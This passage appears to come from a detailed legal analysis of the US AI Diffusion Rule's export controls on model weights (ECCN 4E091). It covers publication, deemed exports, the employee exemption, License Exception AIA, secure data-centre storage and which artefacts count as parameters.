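The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to addressing whether information posted without authorisation counts as published in 2016, when a commenter said the proposed definition did not seem to address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed, and noted that other laws and regulations address such cases. Its reply could mean that unauthorised posting falls outside the definition, so the information stays under control, or that the EAR are not concerned with ownership and owners must rely on other law, such as trade secret law.

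The context slightly favours the second reading. Other commenters had called internet posting a loophole and warned of "intentional abuse", but BIS still confirmed that technology meeting the definition of "published" is not subject to the EAR. However, BIS was writing about technology in general, years before it controlled any weights. The purpose of ECCN 4E091 supports the opposite result. The control is meant to limit the spread of weights, so it would be strange if a thief could end it by publishing them.

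Even if a leak counts as publication, it does not excuse anything done before the weights were posted. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a person who hacks into a database, or uses a password, to transfer technology to themselves causes its release and needs the same authorisation as for an export. A hacker abroad who copied the weights and posted them a week later would already have broken the rule by copying them. Weights that a thief sold privately or shared in a closed forum would not count as published under any interpretation, because the public could not get them.

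The answer would also have affected other developers through Note 2. If leaked weights counted as published, a leak of the world's strongest model would raise M for everyone, and many competitors' closed models could then fall outside the control. If leaked weights did not count, those models would stay under control even though anyone could download a stronger one. BIS did not discuss this possibility.

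A cautious employee who found leaked weights online while the control was in force would have treated them as controlled and asked BIS for an advisory opinion before sending them abroad.

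## When sharing weights counted as an export

Sending covered weights out of the United States was an export, and so was releasing them to a foreign person inside the country, such as a colleague. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on the general definitions in part 734 of the EAR, which mostly date from 2016, and added one large exemption for employees. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* already covered both kinds of export in its version of 6 January 2025.

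Five acts could require a licence under the definitions in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The table's examples involve an American developer in Seattle with a subsidiary in Dublin.

| Act | EAR section | Example | Could the employee exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 734.13(a)(1) | Seattle sends the weights to Dublin | No |
| Deemed export | 734.13(a)(2) | Seattle gives a copy to an Indian engineer in Seattle | Yes |
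| Reexport | 734.14(a)(1) | Dublin sends the weights to Singapore | No |
| Deemed reexport | 734.14(a)(2) | Dublin gives a copy to an Indian engineer in Dublin | Yes |
| In-country transfer | 734.16 | Dublin gives the weights to another company in Ireland | No |

### Moving the file

An export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Emailing model weights abroad, copying them to a server in Ireland and flying to Dublin with them on a hard drive all qualify. A developer that sends weights to its own American employee in Paris has also exported them, because the recipient's nationality doesn't matter, nor does whether the weights stay within one company.

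Under section 734.13(c), an export is classified by its destination regardless of route, so weights that pass through Ireland on their way to Japan are an export to Japan. Moving weights from California to Puerto Rico is not an export.

Whether sharing a download link counts as an export is less clear. Section 734.17 expressly treats making encryption software available to people abroad as an export, unless the sender takes adequate precautions. Section 734.13, which applies to weights, has no such sentence. But according to law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long counted making software available for download outside the United States as an export. If BIS treats weights the same way, a developer exports them by giving a colleague in Singapore a working link, even if the colleague never clicks it.

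Reexports and in-country transfers involve weights that are already abroad. They matter most for models trained on US-controlled chips in other countries, because those weights may never have been in the United States. The Munich company in the earlier example would make a reexport if it sent its weights to Brazil, and an in-country transfer if it gave them to another company in Munich.

An in-country transfer can also happen without a new recipient. BIS defines it as a change in "end use or end user" within the same foreign country, so a company that received weights for medical research and then used them for something else might need a new authorisation. This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people may use for hundreds of things in a week, and it sets no threshold for how different a use must be to count as a change.

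### Giving weights to a foreign person

Inside the United States, whether sharing weights counts as an export depends on whether the recipient is a foreign person. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not. The term also covers foreign governments and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

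The law treats a deemed export as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada. BIS's guidance page *Deemed Exports* refers more loosely to the person's "country or countries of nationality", but section 734.13(b) is the binding text.

Only releases of technology or source code can be deemed exports. Section 734.13 leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security classified model weights as technology (the E in 4E091), and a paragraph of the entry refers to "technology" specified by ECCN 4E091. This left little room to argue that weights are closer to object code because they are numbers that a machine processes and nobody reads. The exemption for employees would also have been pointless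 if deemed exports of weights were impossible.

The foreign person must receive a "release" or other transfer of the technology. BIS defines release as an inspection that reveals the technology, or an oral or written exchange of it. A model may have a hundred billion weights, too many for anyone to learn by looking at a screen, so in practice releasing weights means giving someone a copy or letting them open the file.

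It is less clear whether there is a release when an employee has permission to open the file but never does. The word "reveals" in the definition suggests there is not. But under section 734.18(c), the ability to access properly encrypted technology is not a release, which could imply that the ability to access unencrypted technology is. The first reading fits the definition better, but a company relying on it would need access logs to show that the employee never opened the file.

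Section 734.19 covers passwords and decryption keys. If sending the weights to someone would need authorisation, giving that person the means to decrypt them needs comparable authorisation, provided the sender knows that an unauthorised release would result. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that such a release is highly probable, which it infers from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. An employee who gives a friend abroad the key to the weights is therefore not exempt simply because they didn't ask what the friend wants it for.

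### The exemption for permanent regular employees

Without an exemption, an American developer would have needed authorisation before letting an engineer on a work visa handle its own model's weights. BIS removed most of this burden in section 742.6(a)(13), the same provision that created the worldwide licence requirement. It exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of certain companies, according to the regulatory text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The company or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed allies and partners.

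In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the exemption as covering "persons employed by" these companies, which would include an intern on a summer contract. The binding text is narrower, because it adopts the definition in section 734.20(d)(2). BIS recognises two kinds of permanent and regular employee there. One is a person whom the company employs permanently, "i.e., for not less than a year". The other is a contract employee who meets all of these conditions:

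- the contractual relationship is long-term, and the person works at the company's facilities or at places it assigns, such as a remote site;
- the company directs and controls the work, including the person's schedule and duties;
- the person works full time and only for that company;
- the person signs a certification not to disclose confidential information.

If a staffing agency supplied the contractor, the agency must have no other role in the work. It must also have no access to controlled technology unless the regulations or a licence authorise it.

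The table applies the definition to people who are all foreign persons and who would receive the weights in the United States.

| Recipient | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a permanent job at an American developer | Yes | Employment for at least a year |
| Contractor on a two-year, full-time assignment that meets all the conditions | Yes | Counts as a contract employee |
| Contractor who also has other clients | No | Does not work exclusively for the company |
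| Intern on a three-month contract | No | Employment is too short |
| Visiting researcher on the staff of a Brazilian university | No | Does not work for the developer, and Brazil is not a listed destination |
| Freelance evaluator who tests models for several developers | No | Neither full time nor exclusive |
| Evaluator on the permanent staff of an American testing organisation | Probably | May qualify through the testing organisation |

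It is unclear whether new staff meet the one-year test, which could mean that a person must already have worked for the company for a year or that the job must be meant to last at least that long. The second reading seems better, because "permanently" describes the kind of job, and a new engineer on an open-ended contract has a permanent one. It would also cover an intern on a placement of a year or more. Part-time employees could qualify too, since only contract employees must work full time.

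It is also unclear whether the exemption covers people who work for an outside testing organisation. Section 742.6(a)(13) refers to employees of companies in listed destinations and does not expressly require the developer to employ them. On its face, the exemption therefore covers an evaluator employed by the testing organisation and a visiting professor with a permanent post at a Canadian university. But the definition comes from a section about entities that release technology to their own staff, and BIS may have meant to cover only that situation. A developer that wanted outsiders to examine its weights would have had good reason to ask BIS first.

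The Bureau of Industry and Security has considered the case of a company that wants to share proprietary information with a university team that includes a Chinese researcher. If the company and the team have agreed not to publish the information, the company must classify it under the export rules, discuss with the university the nationality of any foreign nationals who will have access, and obtain any required authorisation before the transfer. To share model weights, the company would also have needed to know whether each foreign team member was a permanent regular employee, and a doctoral student on a scholarship might not be an employee at all.

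### What the exemption left out

The exemption did not depend on nationality. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American AI company could receive the weights in California without a licence, but the company would have needed one to send them to China. The rules for other technology are stricter. When a company abroad wants to release controlled technology to an employee from a third country, one route in section 734.20(c) requires it to screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed destinations. BIS's examples include regular travel to these countries, business relationships there and a salary from one of them. An employee with such contacts is presumed to raise a risk of diversion, and the company must keep its screening records for at least five years. The exemption for weights used the definition of an employee from section 734.20 but did not require any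 of this screening.

BIS therefore left the risk from insiders largely to employers, even though the rule assumed that one stolen copy could do extreme damage. The choice can be defended on practical grounds, because a developer cannot train a model if its engineers need individual licences to work on it, and a company already has strong commercial reasons to watch who can copy its most valuable file.

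One licence requirement may still have applied despite the exemption. Section 742.6(a)(13) lifted only "the license requirements in this paragraph", those based on regional stability. ECCN 4E091 also had an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea under other sections of the EAR. A release to an Iranian engineer in Seattle is a deemed export to Iran, so the developer might still have needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns more generally that, outside fundamental research, releasing controlled technology to an Iranian national would most likely require a licence.

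The exemption was also limited to releasing weights to a person, and did not cover moving the file to another country. An Indian engineer with a permanent job in Seattle could work with the weights there, but needed authorisation to take them to Bangalore. Sending the file to a permanent employee in the developer's London office was an ordinary export. License Exception AIA would usually have covered this, subject to its own conditions.

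The exemption did apply abroad once the weights were lawfully there. An American company's London office could let an Indian employee open them there, because that was a deemed reexport. Giving a British employee access in the same office was not a deemed reexport, since the term covers only releases in one country to nationals of another.

A company based outside the listed destinations could not use the exemption. A Brazilian company that had obtained weights under a licence, for example, would have had to rely on the older exclusions in section 734.20 to share them with an Indian employee in São Paulo. One of these, the screening route, required that the release stay within a country where the company operated and that the company have effective procedures against diversion.

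### Encrypted files

Encryption could keep a transfer from counting as an export, but only while the weights stayed encrypted. Under section 734.18(a)(5), sending, taking or storing technology is not an export, reexport or transfer if four conditions hold, as BIS sets them out:

- the technology is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it;
- the encryption complies with the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, along with official guidance on matters such as key management, or is at least as effective;
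- nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed destination (Country Group D:5).

End-to-end encryption here means that the data is never unencrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means of decryption. A cloud service that encrypts files but holds the keys itself does not meet this definition.

A company may encrypt the file at the edge of its own network instead of on the employee's computer, because the definition allows for a "security boundary" around the sender or recipient. The boundary has to be within one country, so a developer whose internal network connects Seattle and Bangalore cannot treat the two offices as one place and send unencrypted weights between them.

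The provision covers sending and storing encrypted files, but it does not authorise anyone to open them. If an employee sends properly encrypted weights to a researcher in Vietnam, the transfer is not an export. If the employee also gives the researcher the key, section 734.19 requires the same kind of authorisation as sending the weights unencrypted would have.

### Laptops, foreign servers and remote logins

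Carrying unencrypted weights abroad on a laptop is an export, because section 734.13 covers "taking" an item out of the country. This applies even if the traveller plans to bring the file home or never opens it. If the weights are properly encrypted, the traveller can use the exclusion in section 734.18(a)(5), since the sender and the recipient may be the same person.

The encryption provision covers a traveller who takes encrypted weights to Japan, but probably not one who takes them to China. Data passing through the internet does not count as stored, but a file on a laptop in a Beijing hotel is not passing through the internet, and the traveller has put it there on purpose. The provision also does not clearly cover a traveller who decrypts the weights after arriving in Tokyo. Unencrypted weights are then outside the United States, so the safer assumption is that the traveller has exported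 them.

A developer could likewise keep an encrypted backup on a server in Brazil without exporting the weights, as long as no one else held the keys. It could not use that backup to serve Brazilian customers, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The encryption provision therefore helped with backups and transmission but did little for developers that wanted to run their models in foreign data centres.

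A foreign company that trained a model on rented servers in the United States needed authorisation to take the weights home. In the text that AGORA reproduces, BIS also warned the cloud providers involved. A provider that helped to train covered weights for a company based outside the listed destinations was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider was to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked aiding and abetting a violation.

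Whether remote access from abroad counted as an export depended on what the server sent back. If an employee in Tokyo started a training job on a server in Oregon and received only progress reports, the weights stayed in the US. If the employee downloaded a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), that was an export to Japan. Read strictly, the rule also covered an engineer abroad who displayed a few parameters on screen while looking for a bug, because ECCN 4E091 set no minimum number of parameters. BIS would have had little reason to pursue such a case, but a careful company would have blocked remote users from reading the weights file.

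### Apps, APIs and remote use of a model

Using a model through an app or API was not an export of its weights, because the weights stayed on the developer's server and the user could not inspect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security described apps and APIs in the rule's preamble as a form of access "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions".

The approach followed BIS's earlier position on remote software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held in several advisory opinions that a company did not export software by hosting it on a US server for foreign users, provided that the users could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. BIS had also concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the EAR. It narrowed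 that position in November 2026 with new controls on remote access to chips.

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. Doing so is not an export if the customized weights stay on the developer's server in the United States and the customer can only send requests to them, but letting a customer in Brazil download the weights is an export. An app that runs the model on the user's own device contains the weights, unlike an app that sends requests to a server.

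The location of the server also matters. A user in São Paulo can query a model in Virginia without any export of weights. If the developer copied the model to a data centre in São Paulo to offer faster service, it would be exporting the weights, even if no Brazilian customer could open the file.

Collecting millions of a model's answers to train another model was not an export of the first model's weights either, because answers are not parameters. A competitor could learn a good deal this way without obtaining the weights. The new model's weights could still come under ECCN 4E091 through the rule on synthetic data, which would restrict where the competitor could send them if they were subject to the EAR. The earlier API use would still not count as an export.

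## Getting permission: licences, exceptions and storage conditions

Since the licence requirement applied worldwide, a developer needed a licence or a licence exception for every export of covered weights. How easily it could get permission depended mostly on where the recipient had its headquarters. A British company could receive the weights under License Exception AIA, without a licence application, if it kept them in a secure enough data centre. A Nigerian company could not receive them under that exception, and BIS would review any licence application with a presumption of denial.

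### The 19 listed destinations

Paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 lists the United States and 18 allies and partners:

- in North America, the United States and Canada;
- in Europe, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

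The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two criteria in the preamble. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local conditions had to encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. The preamble does not explain how any country met or missed these criteria.

The list omits Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Poland. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that the omitted countries include close allies as well as countries that US officials associate with evasion. The law firm says Washington left them out because it did not think they had adopted export controls on AI chips and computing power like its own.

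A country outside the list could get better access to chips, but not to model weights, by giving the United States security assurances. BIS could add such countries to paragraph (b) of the supplement, which was empty when it issued the rule, and raise their chip quotas by up to 100 percent. The review policy for weights referred only to paragraph (a), so these assurances would not have helped a Polish company that wanted a copy of an American model.

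### How BIS would have reviewed applications

Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would apply a presumption of denial to end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were outside the listed destinations. Several law-firm summaries describe a broader policy. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the presumption as covering every licence application for weights, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) also mentions no limit on the presumption.

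The mistake probably comes from BIS. One passage of the preamble applies the presumption to "every license application" for these weights and cites the wrong paragraph of the regulations. A page later, the preamble limits the presumption to destinations outside the list and adds a presumption of approval for the listed ones. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (Nikakhtar, Pozza and colleagues, 2025) follows the later passage.

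Even the later passage does not match the regulation, which is binding. The passage's test is based on where the weights are going, while the test in section 742.6(b)(14) is based on where the end user has its headquarters. The table shows how much the result depends on which text is applied.

| Application to send weights to | "Every application" passage | Destination passage | Section 742.6(b)(14) |
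|---|---|---|---|
| A British company in London | Denial | Approval | No presumption of denial |
| An Indian company's office in London | Denial | Approval | Denial |
| An American company's data centre in São Paulo | Denial | Denial | No presumption of denial |
| A Brazilian company in São Paulo | Denial | Denial | Denial |

"No presumption of denial" is weaker than a presumption of approval. The parallel policy for chips explicitly includes a presumption of approval for the listed destinations, but the policy for weights doesn't mention those destinations. A British applicant could have cited the preamble, which does include the presumption of approval.

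The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could grant a licence despite the presumption of denial. It wrote that it had to make sure the end user posed no risk of diversion and had adequate security, so an applicant would have had to prove both. BIS did not say what proof would be enough. A licence would generally have lasted four years, compared with one year for the most advanced chips. Four years is a long time for permission to export a frontier model's weights, although BIS could set a different period in the licence.

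### License Exception AIA

Most lawful exports of covered weights would probably have relied on License Exception AIA. Section 740.27(a)(3), in the text that AGORA reproduces, sets three conditions:

1. The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in a listed destination.
2. The recipient is not located in Macau or an arms-embargoed destination.
3. The weights will be stored in a facility that meets paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748.

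An American company could therefore put its model in its own data centre almost anywhere, including Poland, India or Brazil, without a licence, provided that the building and staff met the security conditions. A Polish company could not receive a copy this way, even if it was in the same city as the data centre.

The exception's conditions apply to the recipient, not the exporter. A Brazilian company that lawfully held covered weights could have used the exception to send them to a German company. Gibson Dunn at one point describes the exception as covering exports by companies from the listed destinations, but the text has no such requirement.

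The exception required less paperwork for weights than for chips. Before sending chips, the exporter had to get a signed certification from the recipient and, for very large orders, send it to BIS. This requirement did not apply to weights. According to the preamble, the exporter still had to tell the recipient the ECCN of the weights, although the heading of the relevant paragraph mentions only chips and their related software and technology. An exporter could easily have avoided the question by including "ECCN 4E091" in an email. The exporter also had to keep records of its use of the exception.

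The exception is harder to apply to corporate groups with companies both inside and outside the listed destinations. Suppose a London company belongs to a Chinese group. The first condition contains the word "or", so the company seems to qualify because its own headquarters is in London. But under the preamble, nobody can use the exception to send weights to an entity whose ultimate parent is outside the listed destinations. The preamble's version makes much more sense, since the Chinese parent could ask the London company for the weights. It also fits the review policy, under which the London company would face a presumption of denial. An exporter that relied on the "or" would have taken a large risk.

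The "or" makes sense for a Brazilian subsidiary of an American company. The subsidiary may have its own headquarters in São Paulo, but its ultimate parent is in a listed destination, and the preamble confirms elsewhere that this is enough. Oddly, the subsidiary would do worse if it needed a licence, because section 742.6(b)(14) applies the presumption of denial if either its own headquarters or its parent's is outside the list.

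Individuals do not fit the exception well either, because it covers "entities" with a headquarters. An independent researcher in Toronto has no headquarters in the ordinary sense, and neither does a foreign intern in Seattle, who would fall outside the exemption for permanent regular employees. A developer could argue that it was itself the recipient when it gave the intern access. But the EAR treat a deemed export as an export to the person's own country, so asking BIS would have been safer than relying on this argument.

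The decision table puts these rules together. It assumes that the weights are covered and that no other exemption applies.

| Recipient's headquarters | Where the recipient is | License Exception AIA | If it applies for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed destination, with any parent also in one | Listed destination | Yes, with secure storage | Presumption of approval, according to the preamble |
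| Listed destination, with any parent also in one | Elsewhere, but not arms-embargoed | Yes, with secure storage | No presumption in the regulation; denial according to the preamble |
| Listed destination, with any parent also in one | Arms-embargoed destination or Macau | No | No presumption in the regulation; denial according to the preamble |
| Listed destination, but the parent is outside the list | Anywhere | No, according to the preamble | Presumption of denial |
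| Outside the list, with no parent in a listed destination | Anywhere, including London or New York | No | Presumption of denial |

The third row looks like a gap in the drafting. If an American company wanted to send weights to its own laboratory in Shanghai, section 742.6(b)(14) would not by itself have required BIS to apply a presumption of denial. The policy for chips has no such gap, because it covers both goods going to China and goods going to Chinese companies elsewhere. BIS would still have been very unlikely to approve the Shanghai application, and it could have treated a locally incorporated laboratory as having its own headquarters in China.

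Exporters also needed to check which countries counted as arms-embargoed, since the group includes Cyprus, an EU member, as well as China, Russia and Iran. Law firms' lists differed, with Trade Compliance Resource Hub including Armenia and Azerbaijan but not Cambodia, and Gibson Dunn including Cambodia but not the other two.

### What secure storage meant

License Exception AIA applied the storage conditions from the rule's programme for validated data centres to any facility that received weights, in Germany as well as in Brazil. The preamble describes these conditions as a safeguard for places with a higher risk of diversion, but the exception covered weights only under paragraph (a)(3) of section 740.27, which always required secure storage. The section's easier terms for companies in listed destinations covered only chips and related items.

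Paragraph 14 sets the general level of security. The data centre had to follow NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, at the level of FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and High is its strictest level. The paragraph adds nine measures from the catalogue, including continuous guards and attempts by testers to break into the building. Other requirements included:

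- an annual certification by an outside assessor that FedRAMP recognises and that has already certified a provider at the High level;
- hardware and software that detect and defeat tampering;
- no windows in the areas that contain the servers;
- a guard patrol at all hours, or an intrusion detection system with a response within 15 minutes.

Paragraph 15 deals with attacks on the model itself. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems, log how people used the system, and limit how quickly data could leave.

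This last measure works because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief using all of a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. At 10 kilobytes per second, the same copy would take more than six years. The operator therefore had to determine the output rate each interface needed for its legitimate purpose and limit the interface to that rate.

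Interfaces fast enough to leak the whole model within six months were subject to a stricter condition. For the 2-terabyte file, the dividing line is:

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That rate is slow for a network connection, but at roughly four bytes per token it is enough to serve about a thousand people at 30 tokens a second each. Any popular service would exceed it, so the rule allowed faster interfaces on certain conditions. They had to give access only through a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for sending questions or fine-tuning the model, and the operator had to have reviewed the API and secured it against attempts to extract the weights. An engineer could not have had an ordinary high-speed connection to the server that held the weights.

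The rule does not specify the file size for this calculation. Quantization to four bits per weight would shrink the example model to half a terabyte and lower the threshold to about 32,000 bytes per second. A careful operator would have used the lower threshold, because a thief with access to the server could compress the weights before sending them out.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a vetting plan for everyone who could enter the data centre or use its systems, and to check anyone allowed in without an escort against US sanctions lists. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed destination, and former employees of companies on US restricted-party lists. Someone who had worked for a Chinese company not on those lists could still qualify after further checks on continuing ties. The operator also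 had to run a programme to detect and manage insider threats, following guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

These checks covered a person's employment history, not their citizenship. They were stricter than the exemption for permanent regular employees. A developer could give an engineer the weights in California without screening, but had to vet the same engineer before letting them work unescorted in its data centre in Dublin.

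Together, the three paragraphs limited License Exception AIA to data centres. Neither a laptop in a London office nor an ordinary company server would have met their conditions. To let a colleague in London study the weights, a developer would have had to keep the file in a qualifying facility and give the colleague controlled access, or apply for a licence.

BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, eight months after the compliance date for most of the rule. During those eight months, a developer could apparently have used the exception before its data centre met those requirements, as long as the recipient's headquarters and location qualified.

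### Other licence exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls AIA the only licence exception available for weights. This is nearly true, but the regulations leave a little room for others. ECCN 4E091 expressly rules out three other exceptions: TSR, which covers some technology and software; STA, which covers strategic trade with allies; and ACM, which the rule created for chip manufacturing.

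Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) rules out most of the remaining licence exceptions for exports to 47 destinations, including China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. It also rules them out for any recipient, wherever located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed destination or Macau. The section leaves a few exceptions available, but an exporter would still have had to meet their terms, and most of them were written for other purposes.

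| Exception that section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) spares | What it is for | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|
| AIA | AI chips and weights | Yes, on the conditions above |
| NAC, ACA, HBM and ACM | Chips, computers and memory | None |
| RPL | Servicing and replacing equipment | None in practice |
| TMP, in part | Items sent for inspection, testing or repair | Unlikely |
| TSU, in part | Operating technology and software updates | Unlikely |
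| GOV, in part | US government agencies and staff | Plausible |

Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) does not rule out any licence exceptions for other countries, such as Canada and Brazil. An employee who took weights on a business trip to Toronto might therefore have argued that another part of TMP, the exception for temporary exports, applied. But according to the preamble, AIA was the only exception available, so relying on TMP without written advice from BIS would have been unwise.

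### Training and storage at validated data centres

Validated status for data-centre operators took two forms. Universal status was for companies from the listed destinations and let them build in many countries. National status was open to companies from most other places and covered one country at a time. Paragraphs 7 and 8 of supplement no. 10 limited what companies with either status could do with covered models.

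A validated company needed BIS's permission to train a covered model outside the listed destinations, or to rent computing power to a customer headquartered outside them for training one. It could fine-tune an existing covered model with up to 25 percent of the original training operations, which would be 5 × 10^25 for a model trained with 2 × 10^26. It could also run models for customers and sell them API access.

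A validated company could store covered weights in the listed destinations. Elsewhere, except in arms-embargoed destinations and Macau, it could store them only in a facility that was owned or operated by a company from a listed destination and met the requirements of the same three security paragraphs. An Emirati company with national status could therefore have filled a data centre in Abu Dhabi with American chips but not been allowed to store a covered American model there, even though an American company operating a secure facility nearby could have stored one.

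### The warning to cloud providers

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists circumstances that should make an exporter suspicious. Red flag 28 in that guidance was a warning to cloud providers that helped train covered models for companies based outside the listed destinations.

The preamble gives the example of a US subsidiary of a foreign company. When the cloud provider hands over the finished weights, no export takes place, because both companies are in the United States and the subsidiary is not a foreign person. The subsidiary can then send the weights to its parent in another country within minutes. BIS therefore wanted the provider to ask about the customer's plans before the handover. The flag is not limited to US subsidiaries of foreign companies.

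A provider could estimate the size of a customer's training run from the hardware, but would not necessarily know about training the customer had done elsewhere or synthetic data that added to the total. The flag did not specify how far the provider had to investigate.

The largest American cloud companies might rarely have needed the warning. Nikakhtar and colleagues expected them to be the main early recipients of universal validated status, and a company with that status would have needed BIS's permission to train a covered model for an Indian customer, even if the training took place in Virginia. A provider without validated status could have trained the model there without permission, but the Indian company would then have faced the presumption of denial if it applied to transfer the weights to India.

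## Technical details other than weights

ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's parameters. Many entries on the Commerce Control List have lettered sub-items, but the Bureau of Industry and Security put all of this entry's controlled items in the heading, which lists only parameters. An employee could send a colleague in Brazil the complete training code of a covered model without making an export under this entry, as long as the weights were not included.

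BIS often controls the know-how for making an item as well as the item itself. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips also applied to technology for developing and producing them, under ECCN 3E001. BIS added no similar control on the know-how for making weights. The general entry for computer technology, ECCN 4E001, does not cover that know-how either, because its main paragraph applies to equipment and software in the computer category, and BIS classified weights as neither.

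### Code, recipes, data and reports

Technical note 1 defines a parameter as "any value learned during training". The table applies this definition to the material AI developers most often share.

| Material | Why it is not a parameter |
|---|---|
| Architecture description | Developers design the architecture before training starts |
| Training code | Developers write it, and training only runs it |
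| Hyperparameters (settings such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be) | Developers normally choose them |
| Training recipe (the order of the stages, the mix of data and similar choices) | It describes a method |
| Dataset | The model learns from it |
| Evaluation results | They measure the model |
| Incident report | It describes what the model or its users did |
| Model outputs | The model calculates them in use |

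Technical note 1 adds that parameters "are also known as model weights", and engineers do not use that name for hyperparameters, which are settings of the training program. They do not use it even for hyperparameters that one could call learned, such as those that some developers have a program choose by comparing many short training runs.

The running averages that the training program keeps for each weight are a closer case. The program uses them to make better adjustments and to resume an interrupted run. They are calculated during training but cannot be used to run the model, so they are probably not parameters either. The question rarely matters in practice, because developers usually save the averages in the same checkpoint as the weights. Any checkpoint that contains the weights is controlled.

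ECCN 4E091 did not cover datasets, even those generated by a covered model. A developer could send a million of its model's answers to a company in India without authorisation under that entry.

Model outputs could matter in the unusual case of a model extraction attack, in which someone sends a model carefully chosen requests and uses the answers to work out some of its parameters or build a close copy of it. The security conditions for data centres required operators to guard against such attacks. The answers are still outputs, but any parameters the attacker recovered would be values the model had learned in training, and sending them on could be an export.

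### Partial weights, adapters and quantised copies

The entry covered even part of a covered model's weights, so it applied to a single layer, or to one file of a model split into fifty. However, the heading refers to parameters "for" a model, which could mean only a set that makes the model work. That reading would fit the reason for the control, since a single layer is useless to a terrorist organisation. But it would also let an exporter send the fifty files separately, so BIS would have had good reason to reject it.

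A description of a model's weights, such as a chart of how large the values in each layer are or a statement that a layer has 100 million of them, does not contain any of the learned values. A research note that printed a few hundred of the actual values did contain part of the weights.

Adapters are harder. The most common kind is a correction made from two narrow grids of numbers, which the program adds to the original weights:

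new weights = W + B × A

If W connects 10,000 inputs to 10,000 outputs, it has 100 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together have 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. Training produced those numbers, so they are learned values, but it is unclear which model they belong to. If they belong to the fine-tuned model, its total training operations include the original training, and an adapter for a covered model is covered. If the adapter counts as a separate small model, its training operations would usually be far below 10^26.

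The first reading is better, because an adapter does nothing without the original weights and technical note 2 counts fine-tuning as part of a model's training. Oddly, it means the developer would have needed the same authorisation to send the adapter as to send the whole model, even though the adapter alone would be useless to a thief. An adapter for a published model was generally outside the control if the extra training stayed within the allowance for models derived from published weights.

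The same reasoning applies to a file of differences between two versions of a covered model, because someone who has the older version can add the differences to obtain the newer one. The ordinary-language instructions a developer writes to steer a model, often called a system prompt, are not learned values, though they can change its behaviour as much as an adapter does.

Quantised copies were almost certainly covered, including those made in the United States. The only express mention of quantisation is in the note to the foreign direct product rule, which concerns weights produced abroad, but that note treats a quantised model as something ECCN 4E091 already describes. Rounding the weights also does not change how many operations the developer used to train the model.

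### Distilled models and safety classifiers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student's weights are new numbers, so they are not a copy or a part of the teacher's. Whether ECCN 4E091 covered them depended on technical note 3's rule on synthetic data.

Suppose a closed teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a student model took 3 × 10^24 and learned entirely from the teacher's unpublished answers. The rule would have covered the student because the teacher's operations counted too, even though the student's own training was only 3% of the threshold.

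Read literally, the rule also covered some very small safety tools. Developers often train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to detect dangerous answers from a larger model. Training one might take 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold. If more than a tenth of that training used unpublished answers from the teacher above, the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations counted towards the classifier's total, so the rule covered its weights. An employee would then have needed a licence to give the classifier to a safety researcher in Switzerland, because the exception for weights did not extend to Swiss organisations.

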